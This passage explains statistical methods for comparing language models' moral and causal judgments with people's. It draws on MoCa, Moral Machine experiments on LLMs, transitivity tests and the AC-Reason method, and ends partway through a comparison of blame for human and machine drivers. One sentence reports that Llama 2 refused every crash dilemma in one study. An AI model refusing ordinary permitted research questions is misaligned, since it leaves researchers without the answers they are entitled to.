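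When most items in a dataset have the same correct answer, a model can achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on detecting six moral concerns in 16,123 Reddit comments. Accuracy was between 90% and 98% for each concern, mainly because most comments did not express it and the models correctly marked it absent. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives no credit for correctly marking a concern absent, and GPT-4's F1 score for care was only .53.

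Researchers can also compare the model with another person. In 2026, Machidon reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label of three annotators on 88% to 89% of items, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Although these figures are similar, they are not directly comparable, because a majority filters out one person's odd judgments and is therefore easier to match than an individual. With two possible labels and three annotators, 88.1% agreement between pairs implies that the average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time. But that figure overstates how well people agree, because each annotator helped to form the majority. A fair comparison would measure the model's agreement with each annotator separately.

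A kappa statistic corrects agreement for chance. It equals (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. Machidon's paper gives kappas of about .85 for the three models against the human majority and .755 among the annotators. This difference is weak evidence that the models agree with people better than people agree with one another, because the reported figures imply a chance level of about 22% for the models and 51% for the annotators. If *c* were 51% in both cases, the models' kappa would be about .77.

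An overall score can also hide a category in which a model does about as well as random guessing. Gemma 12B, a small open model in the same study, matched the majority on 78.5% of all items, but on only 50.5% of those that asked which of two outcomes was better for overall welfare.

For ratings, researchers can ask how many people's ratings must be averaged to come as close to the population average as the model does. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* calls a similar figure the "number needed to beat". In one of its tests, GPT-4 and human participants rated how positive or negative words were in context. GPT-4's rank correlation with published ratings averaged .75, compared with .55 for individual participants, and it took the average of 11 participants to beat GPT-4. With Pearson's correlation, no number of participants did better than GPT-4, so this baseline also depends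 on the measure.

In Dillion and colleagues' data, individual moral ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so one randomly chosen person's rating would estimate the average with a mean squared error of roughly 1.35², or 1.8. The average of *n* people's ratings would have an error of about 1.8/*n*. GPT-5's rating is about as accurate as the average of two people's ratings, and Qwen's is about as accurate as the average of three. GPT-3.5's is slightly less accurate than one person's. These models could be useful for choosing stories to pilot, but averaging four people's ratings would be more accurate than using any of the models.

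The most demanding standard is for a model to match people's average judgments as closely as a second sample of people would. For Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, that meant a gap of 0.23 points, the difference between random halves of the participants.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

Researchers use significance tests to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, but with enough participants almost any difference will be significant. If 940 people rated a story and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.35, a gap of only 0.09 points between their average and the model's rating would be significant, though few researchers would reject a model for a gap that small. With very few participants, even a large gap may not be significant, and it would be a mistake to report this as a match.

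An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is small enough not to matter. The researcher chooses a tolerance, *δ*, and tests whether the true difference is above −*δ* and whether it is below *δ*. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the difference is within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*δ* and *δ*.

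Suppose the tolerance is 0.6 points and a model rates a story 0.3 points above the human average. With a standard deviation of 1.35, the result depends on how many people rated it:

| Ratings | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.52 | Significantly different from zero, but within the tolerance |
| 10 | −0.67 to 1.27 | −0.48 to 1.08 | Neither a difference nor equivalence established |

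The tolerance should depend on the intended use. If a researcher wants the model to find pairs of stories that differ in severity by at least one point, errors below 0.5 on each story cannot reverse the order of a pair, so 0.5 is a reasonable tolerance. A developer who only wants to know whether a chatbot will condemn serious wrongdoing can accept much larger errors. The tolerance should not be smaller than the gap between two human samples, or a new group of participants would fail the test.

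Researchers should fix the tolerance, the measure and the set of stories before they run the model. Otherwise they can set the tolerance just above the error they found, or choose the measure that favors the model they prefer. Either GPT-5 or Qwen could have come out ahead, depending on whether researchers chose correlation or squared error.

A model can pass an equivalence test on signed bias and still be far from people on most stories. On the original scenarios, the 95% interval for GPT-5's signed bias was −0.22 to 0.23, well within a tolerance of 0.5, but the model typically missed by about 0.95 points. A test of level should use the mean absolute error and require the upper end of its confidence interval to fall below the tolerance. Resampling the stories gives an interval that accounts for the choice of stories. If Qwen's errors were roughly normally distributed, its mean absolute error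 was about 0.6, so it would probably fail such a test at a tolerance of 0.5.

A small average error can hide a few very large ones. Researchers should therefore also report how many stories fall outside the tolerance and list the largest errors, so that readers can see whether the model is slightly off on many stories or far off on a few.

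## Comparing how much each feature of a story counts

A model can match people's answers to most stories in a set even if its answers depend on different features than people's answers do. In the merry-go-round story, Billy breaks the rule and also arrives after Suzy, so someone who always names the rule-breaker as the cause and someone who always names the latecomer will both pick Billy. Suppose researchers write 100 stories of this kind and ask whether a particular person in each story caused the damage.

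| The person in question | Number of stories | Judge who looks only at rules | Judge who looks only at order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule and arrived last | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Did neither | 45 | No | No |
| Only broke the rule | 5 | Yes | No |
| Only arrived last | 5 | No | Yes |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 stories, although each decides by a feature that the other ignores. A model could reach 90% agreement with people in the same way, but it would poorly predict their judgments of new stories in which only one of the features is present. To detect this, researchers have to measure the effect of each feature separately.

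### The average marginal component effect

The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a factor with two attributes, A and B, it is:

AMCE = (average answer to stories with A) − (average answer to stories with B)

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For a model, researchers can instead use the probability it assigns to yes. If stories with an abnormal event average .75 and stories without one average .50, the effect of abnormality is .25, or 25 percentage points. Nie and colleagues report an effect of this size for the people who judged the MoCa stories. The effect can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the factor makes no difference on average.

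Researchers calculate the effect once for people and once for the model, then compare the two. Any constant difference in level drops out.

The size of a feature's effect depends partly on how the other features vary across the stories. Suppose someone always saves the larger group in an emergency, and saves the younger group when the two are the same size. If the groups are the same size in every story, the effect of age is 1. If they are the same size in only a fifth of the stories, and age is unrelated to group size in the others, the effect of age is .2. The person's priorities are the same in both cases, so an effect from one set of stories is not comparable with an effect from another.

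### What MoCa found in 2023

MoCa was an early attempt to compare these effects in people and language models. Its causal stories came from 20 papers and its moral stories from only four. Twenty-five participants judged each story, and each participant judged five or six stories. All were native English speakers from the United States and Britain. Two annotators labeled the causal factors, and their labels overlapped by 89%. The original papers had already specified the factors in the moral stories.

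The models included GPT-2, several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and GPT-4. These were the results for three chat models:

| Model | Agreement, causal | AUC, causal | Agreement, moral | AUC, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | .61 | 41.9% | .74 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | 35.4% | .51 | 40.3% | .65 |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% | .57 | 37.1% | .59 |

GPT-4 had the highest agreement of all the models on both sets, but on the moral stories it still scored below a program that always answers "ambiguous" (46.8%). GPT-4 could also have given that answer, because the prompt allowed chat models to say "not sure". Nie and colleagues counted this as a probability of .5, which falls in the ambiguous band. They collected only one answer per story from chat models because ten repeats on a few stories had always produced the same response.

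The "not sure" label was a poor measure of ambiguity in the human answers. A story counted as ambiguous when people disagreed with one another, even if most of them were quite certain of their own answers. A model's "not sure" describes confidence in its own answer, which can be high on a story that divides people. The low agreement scores therefore partly reflect this mismatch. The AUC avoids the problem because it leaves out the ambiguous stories, and GPT-4's AUC of .74 shows some ability to separate acts that most people permit from acts that most people don't. But only 10 of the moral stories had a clear no, so the 95% interval is roughly .57 to .91 by a standard approximation.

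The paper's intervals for agreement also look too narrow, at plus or minus 5.9 points for GPT-4 on the causal stories and 8.9 on the moral ones. Several scores in the same table correspond to a whole number of stories plus a half (35.1% of 144 is 50.5), which suggests that the calculation counted each story twice. With 144 and 62 independent stories, the margins would be about 8 and 12 points, and GPT-4's small lead on the moral stories would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

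The effects of individual factors were more informative. The middle column of the table gives people's tendency as Nie and colleagues describe it, based partly on earlier research.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal or normal event | Name the abnormal event as the cause | GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) did so more strongly than people; three small models showed no such tendency |
| Breach of a rule or of a statistical norm | Name the breach of a rule more often | GPT-4 and Claude v1 were similar to people; davinci-v3 and ChatGPT leaned strongly the other way |
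| Act benefits the agent or only others | Favour acts that also benefit the agent | GPT-4, ChatGPT and davinci-v3 favoured acts that benefit only others; Claude v1 seemed closer to people |
| Inevitable or avoidable harm | Permit inevitable harm more readily | GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude v1 did so much more strongly than the other models |
| Personal or impersonal force | Permit personal force less readily | Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT did so |
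| Harm as a side effect or as a means | Permit side effects more readily | No model showed a clear preference |

Newer and larger models generally agreed more with people, but the effect of each story feature on their judgments did not steadily approach its effect on people's. Claude v1 and ChatGPT seemed to differ on self-benefit and personal force, even though developers had trained both on people's preferences. Nie and colleagues point out that a model has no life to protect, so developers may welcome a gap between models and people on self-benefit.

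Some of the differences may have arisen because the models misunderstood the stories. The researchers took 80 cases in which one of four models disagreed with people, asked the model to explain its answer, and checked the explanation for errors about the story's facts. The small model text-curie-001 misstated the facts in 11 of its 20 cases and Claude v1 in 4 of 20, while GPT-4 made no such errors. GPT-4's disagreements therefore seem to be real differences in judgment, although 20 cases is a small sample.

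In another test, GPT-3 models labelled the factor in a passage that annotators had already picked out. GPT-3.5 (davinci-v2) identified the type of norm correctly 97.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for always giving the more common label. It distinguished means from side effects correctly 57.9% of the time, below the 62.5% for the same baseline. A model is unlikely to give weight to a distinction it can't recognise, which may explain why davinci-v2 showed no clear preference for side effects. The test did not include GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to that model.

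Within the same model, the prompting method considerably changed the effects of abnormality and self-benefit but had little influence on the effect of inevitability. All the models are long obsolete, so these results are now of historical interest. Sauter and Schirmer's 2026 experiment, which added consequences, emotion and family ties, is better evidence of how recent models respond to changes in a story, though it tested different features.

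### Confounding between stories

MoCa's effects are hard to interpret even for the models of 2023, because nobody assigned the factors to the stories at random. For example, the judge who looks only at rules says yes to 45 of the 50 people in the invented stories who arrived last, and to 5 of the 50 who did not. The AMCE of arriving last is therefore .9 − .1, or .8, although the judge ignores the order of arrival. The effect is large because most of the people who arrived last also broke the rule.

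Differences between source papers can mislead in the same way. Suppose people permit harm in 70% of cases when the story is about a trolley and in 30% when it is about a hospital, whether or not the harm was avoidable. The trolley paper has eight stories with inevitable harm and two with avoidable harm, and the hospital paper has the reverse. The averages are:

- inevitable harm: (8 × .7 + 2 × .3)/10 = .62
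- avoidable harm: (2 × .7 + 8 × .3)/10 = .38

The calculation gives an effect of .24, but inevitability makes no difference within either paper. A model that judged trolley and hospital stories alike would have an effect of zero. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that people care about inevitability and the model does not, when people and the model differ only in how they judge the hospital stories.

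Nie and colleagues argue that the factors should be close to random because the stories come from many papers that tested different theories. This is more plausible for the causal stories, which come from 20 sources, than for the moral stories, which come from four. They also acknowledge that how they selected stories may have biased the estimates.

The selection of causal stories probably favours people. The researchers looked for pairs of stories for which the original experiment had found a significant change in human judgment, and such pairs are likely to show large human effects. A model that responded to a factor just as strongly in general, but on different stories, would seem less sensitive than people on this set.

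Some effects are also estimated from very few stories. The counts in the labelling test imply that only ten moral stories were coded for whether the agent intervened on the instrument of harm or on a victim, six of one kind and four of the other. If the share of yes answers varies between stories with a standard deviation of .25, the standard error of the effect is .25 × √(1/6 + 1/4), or .16, so the 95% interval extends about 32 percentage points either way. An interval that wide would explain why the researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had any tendency on this factor.

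Most of the other moral factors had 48 stories. If these were split evenly, the margin for people would be about 14 points. For a chat model that gives only a firm yes or no, the standard deviation is nearer .5, so the margin would be about 28 points. Many of the apparent differences between people and chat models could fall within these margins.

Researchers could remove much of the confounding without collecting new data by comparing only stories that are versions of each other from the same experiment. MoCa includes some of these and records where each story came from. Keeping the setting constant would make the estimates less biased, but using fewer stories would make them noisier.

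### Randomised dilemmas

Randomising a story's features separates their effects. The best-known example is the Moral Machine experiment of Awad and colleagues (2018), an online study in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A program generated the dilemmas, randomly varying the characters' age, number, status and other attributes. With enough dilemmas, young characters appear in larger groups about as often as old ones do, so the measured effect of age is not due to group size.

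According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million participants made 39.61 million choices. In this experiment, the AMCE is the probability of sparing characters with one attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the other. The worldwide effect for sparing the younger was .49. In a choice between one young and one old group, the two probabilities add up to 1, so .49 means that people spared the younger in (1 + .49)/2, or about 75%, of such choices. In Japan, the effect for sparing the larger group was .374, the weakest of 130 countries, but about 69% of choices still favoured the larger group.

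Takemoto applied this method to four language models and found that their preferences mostly had the same direction as people's but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Commercial models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, had preferences relatively close to people's. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer. But updating a model did not consistently bring it closer, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

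These exaggerated preferences have two possible explanations. The model may give a feature more weight than a typical person does, or it may give the feature an ordinary weight but apply it without exception. For example, if 75% of people would spare the younger group and a model always sides with the majority, its effect is 1, about twice the human figure. The model gives the same answer as most people, and the gap arises because the human average includes those who disagree. If the second explanation is right, the model would predict majority verdicts reasonably well but would predict poorly how many people hold them.

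Researchers often combine the differences on all the factors into a single distance score, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does for newer models, using 10,000 scenarios and nine factors. Such a score cannot distinguish exaggeration from other kinds of error. The invented example below shows this with three factors and the same Euclidean distance as the 48-country study of moral concerns.

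| | Effect of group size | Effect of age | Effect of fitness | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .5 | .3 | .1 | – |
| Model that doubles every effect | 1.0 | .6 | .2 | .59 |
| Model that chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | .59 |
| Model that swaps size and age | .3 | .5 | .1 | .28 |

The model that doubles every effect gives the factors the same relative weights as people do, yet it is exactly as far from people as a model whose answers don't depend on the dilemma. The model that gives more weight to age than to numbers has the best score. Researchers should therefore report each effect separately and compare the effects' proportions as well as their sizes.

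Ahmad and Takemoto report the human effects inconsistently. They give the effect of gender as .1 in one passage and .3 in another, and the effect of obeying the law as both .3 and .4. A model with a gender effect of .3 would exaggerate the human preference under the first gender figure but match it under the second.

The prompt can affect a study's results even when the characters are randomised. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also ran Moral Machine dilemmas on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it preferred to save fewer characters, whereas Takemoto had found a tendency to save more. The later study suggests that the system prompt, the general instructions that come before a question, may explain the difference. Takemoto's prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while the later study's prompt contained no such suggestion. The later study did not test this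 explanation, and the two studies also described the characters differently. Llama 2 refused every dilemma in the later study but answered enough of Takemoto's for him to analyse. New option labels alone reversed many preferences in Oh and Demberg's replication, so researchers need to randomise the presentation as well as the characters.

Researchers have also asked models for their reasons, which may show what the models give weight to. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected models' reasons for their choices in 640 crash dilemmas that varied the characters' gender, age, status, fitness and number. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the reasons into 16 types. Eight concerned consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight concerned duties or principles, such as treating everyone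 equally.

Models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and appealed more to consequences when they chose first and explained afterwards. Their reasons also gave more weight to consequences when the groups differed in size. If the reasons given for the same kind of dilemma change with the order of the instructions, they are weak evidence of what decided the choice. A more direct test is to change a feature of the dilemma and see whether the choice changes.

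Gemini's labels were imperfect, with an F1 score of .82 against manual labels on a sample of answers. The categories are also debatable. Samway and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as a duty, but someone could favour it for its consequences.

Crash dilemmas are a narrow basis for conclusions about moral judgment in general. Few everyday decisions involve choosing whether to save an athlete or a doctor, and the human participants were volunteers who found a viral website. The dilemmas are useful because they isolate the effect of each feature, and researchers can apply the same design to broken promises or disputes between colleagues.

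### Whether a model has stable weights

An AMCE can always be calculated, even for a judge with no settled priorities. Suppose a model calls an act of cruelty worse than an act of disloyalty with probability .9 when the cruelty comes first and .3 when the disloyalty does. The average is .6, which looks like a mild concern for cruelty but doesn't describe the model's answers in either order.

Wasson and colleagues tested for stable priorities by checking whether models' choices were transitive. Choices are transitive if, whenever someone judges A worse than B and B worse than C, they also judge A worse than C. A judge who gives each act a fixed score for wrongness and picks the act with the higher score as worse will always make transitive choices. If a judge says that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, the choices form a cycle that no set of fixed scores can reproduce.

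The study had six bands of severity. Each band contained seven short vignettes, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity, and the models judged all 21 possible pairs within each band. The five models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so random variation between repeated answers did not affect the results.

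The researchers applied three standards to each of the 60 sets of probabilities, one set for every combination of model, band and presentation order.

| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely choice in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least .9 | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 |

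The last standard allows a model to switch between rankings, such as placing cruelty above disloyalty on some occasions and below it on others, as long as each ranking is consistent in itself. This still limits the probabilities of its judgments. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking it uses must place A above C, so it must always judge A worse than C. A model that did so only half the time would fail this standard but could pass the first one.

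GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, six of them decisively. DeepSeek's choices fitted a single ranking in nine sets, but never decisively. The choices of Llama 4 and Gemini never met the standard that allows several rankings.

The first standard is strict, so the failures are less serious than they may look. A set fails if even one group of three acts forms a cycle, and a cycle can arise from probabilities very close to .5. A model that chose at random would almost never pass, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices among seven acts are transitive, or about one in 416. That 36 sets out of 60 passed is therefore strong evidence that the models' choices had some structure.

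Presentation order is a more serious problem. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbouring principles would count, but others were not. In one band, for example, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and second from last in the other.

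Such a near-complete reversal suggests a position bias, and averaging over both orders is a sensible remedy. But Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the two orders and all six severity bands at once, so it is unclear how much of the apparently clear ranking came from cancelling a position bias and how much from blending different priorities for grave and minor acts. Averaging over only the two orders within each band would separate these explanations.

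Another reason for caution is that averaging can change whether results meet a standard. If every set could come from switching between rankings, so could their average, but the average can meet this standard even when no individual set does. This happened with Gemini, whose average met the standard although none of its 12 sets did. The average can also fail the first standard when every set passes it. Suppose the probabilities that A is worse than B, B than C, and A than C are .9, .6 and .9 in one set and .2, .9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but their averages are .55, .75 and .45, which form a cycle.

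The content of the rankings is also uncertain, because it may partly reflect how severe the vignettes were. In the averages of the four models that had a clear ranking, violations of physical care were worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Wasson and colleagues note that most participants in an earlier human study put the same two principles in those positions. But people had rated the physical-care vignettes as more severe than the loyalty ones in every band. The most severe band, for example, pairs a boy setting traps to kill stray cats with an ambassador joking about the stupidity of Americans. A model that responded only to severity, regardless of the principle violated, could produce that part of the ranking.

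The study collected no new human choices, so it does not show that people are more consistent than models. Earlier research found that people's moral choices satisfy transitivity under suitable statistical models, but other work found that their preferences also reverse when the framing or order changes. The study's results apply only to answers given without reasoning.

Researchers should calculate each factor's effect separately for each order and each group of stories before averaging. The average is a fair summary if the effects are similar, but if loyalty matters in one order and not in the other, it mainly reflects how often the researcher used each order.

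### Testing whether people and a model differ

A sound comparison starts with matched pairs of stories that differ in only one factor, like the two merry-go-round stories, and with readers randomly assigned to each version. Each setting appears equally often with each attribute, so neither the story's source nor its subject can produce a false effect.

Suppose researchers write 40 such pairs that vary personal force. Personal force lowers the share of people who permit the act by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs. It lowers the model's probability of yes by 35 points, with a standard deviation of 35. The 95% intervals are:

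| | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | −.20 | −.28 to −.12 |
| Model | −.35 | −.46 to −.24 |

Because people and the model judged the same pairs, the researchers should subtract one effect from the other within each pair and average the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of .30, the standard error is .30/√40, or .047. The average difference is −.15, with an interval from −.24 to −.06, so personal force clearly has a larger effect on the model's judgments, even though the intervals for the two separate effects overlap slightly.

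The opposite mistake is to report that people and the model differ because an effect is clear in people but unclear in the model. Suppose the human effect is .25 and the model's is .12, each with a margin of .14. Only the human interval excludes zero. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of .13 has a margin of √(.14² + .14²), or about .20, so its interval runs from −.07 to .33. These data do not show that the factor matters less to the model. Nie and colleagues rightly treat a single effect as inconclusive when its interval includes zero, but showing that a model differs from people requires an interval for the difference.

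When researchers resample participants and stories to calculate that interval, they should keep the two versions of each story together. They also need to allow for the number of tests, since MoCa has eleven factors. If a model responded to all eleven exactly as people do, and the tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 1 − .95¹¹, or 43%. Testing several models would raise it further. Researchers can name a few factors in advance as the main tests, or apply a stricter threshold to every test.

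Finally, some factors have an effect only in combination with others. Suppose personal force makes people 30 points less willing to permit harm when the harm is a means, but makes no difference when the harm is a side effect. In an even mix of stories, the AMCE of personal force is −.15. If force lowered a model's willingness ratings by 15 points in both situations, the model would have the same AMCE, but its effect of force would be off by 15 points in every pair. Researchers who expect such combinations should write four versions of each story, one for each combination of the two factors, and measure the effect of force separately for harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

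## Testing judgments of causation and blame

The outcome of a story can affect judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness, so researchers have to test the two separately. Cushman (2008) measured this difference in *Crime and Punishment* by separately varying what an agent wanted, what the agent believed and whether harm followed. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on the agent's state of mind. Judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. But a bad outcome can sometimes reduce blame. Cushman found that when someone tries and fails to harm a victim, people blame them less if the victim then suffers the harm in some other way than if the victim escapes it.

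### Whether "cause" means "blame"

People's judgments of causation can also depend on whether someone broke a norm. In a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although both took a pen.

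Psychologists disagree about why. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that norms affect causal judgment itself. When people consider how the problem could have been avoided, they imagine the professor following the rule, so his act seems to make the difference. Others think that people answer a question about causation as if it were about blame. Alicke (1992) described a driver who has an accident while speeding home to hide either a present for his parents or cocaine. People were more likely to name the driver as the main cause when he was hiding cocaine, though his reason for speeding had no bearing on the accident.

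The awareness effect supports the blame explanation, since a person who breaks a rule unknowingly contributes just as much to the outcome as one who breaks it knowingly. But people also name malfunctioning machines as causes, which counts against the blame explanation because few people think a machine deserves moral blame. Both explanations may be partly right. A language model could therefore reproduce the human tendency to name norm-breakers as causes either by judging causes as people do or by treating "cause" as a word for "blame".

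The wording of the question matters for the same reason. In the merry-go-round story, both children's weight helped break the horse, but only Billy broke a rule. The answers below are what ordinary usage suggests, not experimental results.

| Question | What it asks | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this child's weight a cause of the break? | Whether it contributed | Yes | Yes |
| Was this child the cause? | Which contribution stands out | No | Yes |
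| Was this child responsible? | Contribution, duty or blame, depending on the reader | Unclear | Yes |

"Did Suzy cause the horse to break?" could mean either of the first two questions. If people answer no and a model answers yes, they may agree about what happened and differ only in how they read the question.

### Giving a model a theory of causation

One story in a widely used test shows this problem. Tom tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex tells Benni that the fertiliser is in the green can, which in fact contains a different chemical. Benni uses it, and the plants that receive both chemicals dry out. The question is whether Benni caused this, and the test's answer is no. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes with three ordinary prompts, because the plants would have survived if Benni had not used the green can. That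 is a good reason to call his act a cause, but most people apparently understood the question differently.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *AC-REASON*, tried to bring models closer to people by combining them with theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular event. Their method has three steps:

1. The model lists the possible causes and the outcome. It records which events occurred, in what order, and which one the question is about.
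2. For each possible cause, the model decides whether it was sufficient for the outcome, whether it was necessary, whether it was an actual cause, whether it violated a norm, and whether someone knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result.
3. A fixed set of rules turns these answers into a verdict.

"Actual cause" here has a technical meaning, due to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An event is an actual cause if the outcome would not have happened without it when we hold some other facts as they actually were. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is an actual cause.

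The rules in the third step are:

| What the model found about the event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | Cause |
| Neither sufficient nor an actual cause | Not a cause |
| Sufficient but not necessary, because another event would also have been enough | Cause if it came first; if the events were simultaneous, norms and knowledge decide |
| An actual cause but not sufficient alone | Cause if it violated a norm or was knowingly harmful; otherwise only if the order of events makes it the most responsible |

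Benni's act was an actual cause but not sufficient alone. He did not know about the mix-up, and Alex's mistake came earlier, so under the rules the answer is no. That answer depends on a debatable step. Benni unknowingly broke Tom's instruction, but Zhang and colleagues do not count this as a violation because he was following what Alex had told him.

The test is the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from the BIG-bench collection. The task has 187 questions, 141 about causation and 46 about intention. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the test's labels.

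| | All questions, model alone | All questions, with AC-Reason | Causation, model alone | Causation, with AC-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 62.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5 | 74.3 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 74.0 | 54.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.0 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
| Average human rater | 69.6 | – | – | – |

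With the method, every model scored above the average human rater. The gains came from the causation questions, but GPT-4's score on intention fell from 81.9% to 76.1%.

### What it means to beat the average person

People score only 69.6% on a test of human judgment because the labels are majority answers, and anyone in the minority counts as wrong. If 90%, 65% and 55% of people give the majority answer to three stories, the average person will score 70% even if everyone understands the stories.

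A model that scores 75% therefore predicts the majority's answer more often than a randomly chosen person gives it. This does not show that the model understands causation better than people do, or that its answers resemble people's more closely in every respect. A model can score higher by ignoring disagreement among people. If the raters came from the same population as the people whose answers determined the labels, a model that gave each answer exactly as often as people do would score about 69.6%, while one that always chose the majority's answer would score 100%.

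The lead over people is also small. With 187 questions, the 95% interval around GPT-4's 75.0% runs from about 69% to 81%, which includes the human average. In a later version of the work, Zhang and colleagues report significance tests against other ways of prompting the same models. Nearly all the p-values are about .002, whether the gain was 3 points or 12. That is the smallest value possible from shuffling ten pairs of runs (2/2¹⁰), so they apparently treated repeated runs as the sample. The tests show that the gains would recur on these questions, but not that they would carry over to new ones.

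The researchers also tested models on AC-Bench, a set of 1,093 questions about causation that mostly uses the stories GPT-4o had moved into new settings. GPT-4 scored 71.8% with the method and 63.8% alone. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 69.7% with the method and 57.1% alone, slightly more than the 53.8% for always answering yes.

Most of GPT-4's gain came from the fixed rules. With only the first two steps, it scored 64.3%. This is decent evidence that the theory helps predict people's answers once a model has read the story, but weak evidence that GPT-4 itself judges causes as people do.

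AC-Bench also has labels for the intermediate judgments, which show where the seven models in the main experiment had trouble:

| Judgment about an event | Range of accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| It violated a norm | 86–89% |
| Someone knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result | 74–80% |
| It was sufficient | 67–84% |
| It was an actual cause | 64–78% |
| It was necessary | 60–83% |

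The models were good at spotting broken rules and worse at working out what would have happened otherwise. Many of these intermediate judgments have correct answers, given the definitions, unlike the final verdicts, so low scores on them reflect real errors.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 takes shortcuts, because its final accuracy depended more on its judgments of necessity than on its judgments of actual causation. This is less convincing because the fixed rules produced the final answers, so the analysis partly shows which of the judgments GPT-4 supplied affected the rules' output.

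### Blaming a driver or a machine

AC-Reason deals only with yes-or-no verdicts on causation and intention. In 2023, Chu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for several kinds of judgment about the same car crashes, and compared crashes involving a human driver with those involving a machine driver.

The first test replicated a Chinese experiment by Liu and Du (2022), in which 325 people read about a partly automated car that killed a pedestrian. People blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than a human driver (7.92 against 7.42 on a scale from 1 to 10) and rated them as more causally responsible (7.90 against 7.22). GPT-4, prompted in Chinese, showed the same pattern for both blame (9.01 against 8.30) and causal responsibility (9.73 against 9.32). GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference on either.

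Results were more mixed in the replication of Hidalgo and colleagues' (2021) American experiment, which described four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. The American participants had judged a driverless car's action as more harmful, less morally right and more intentional than a human driver's, and the car as more responsible. GPT-4's ratings of harm and rightness showed the same pattern. But it rated the car's action as less intentional overall, and the car as less responsible in two of the four accidents. GPT-3.5 rated the car as less responsible in all four. A study's conclusion about whether the models share the human bias would therefore depend on whether it asked about harm or responsibility.

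Because the models might have read about these experiments, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story and preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data. A supermarket chain's driver, or its fully automated vehicle, swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They collected answers from 259 Chinese participants and 234 conversations with each model. The average ratings, again from 1 to 10, were:

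| | Blame, human driver | Blame, machine | Difference | Causal responsibility, human driver | Causal responsibility, machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 6.08 | 6.82 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 6.45 | 7.89 | 1.44 |
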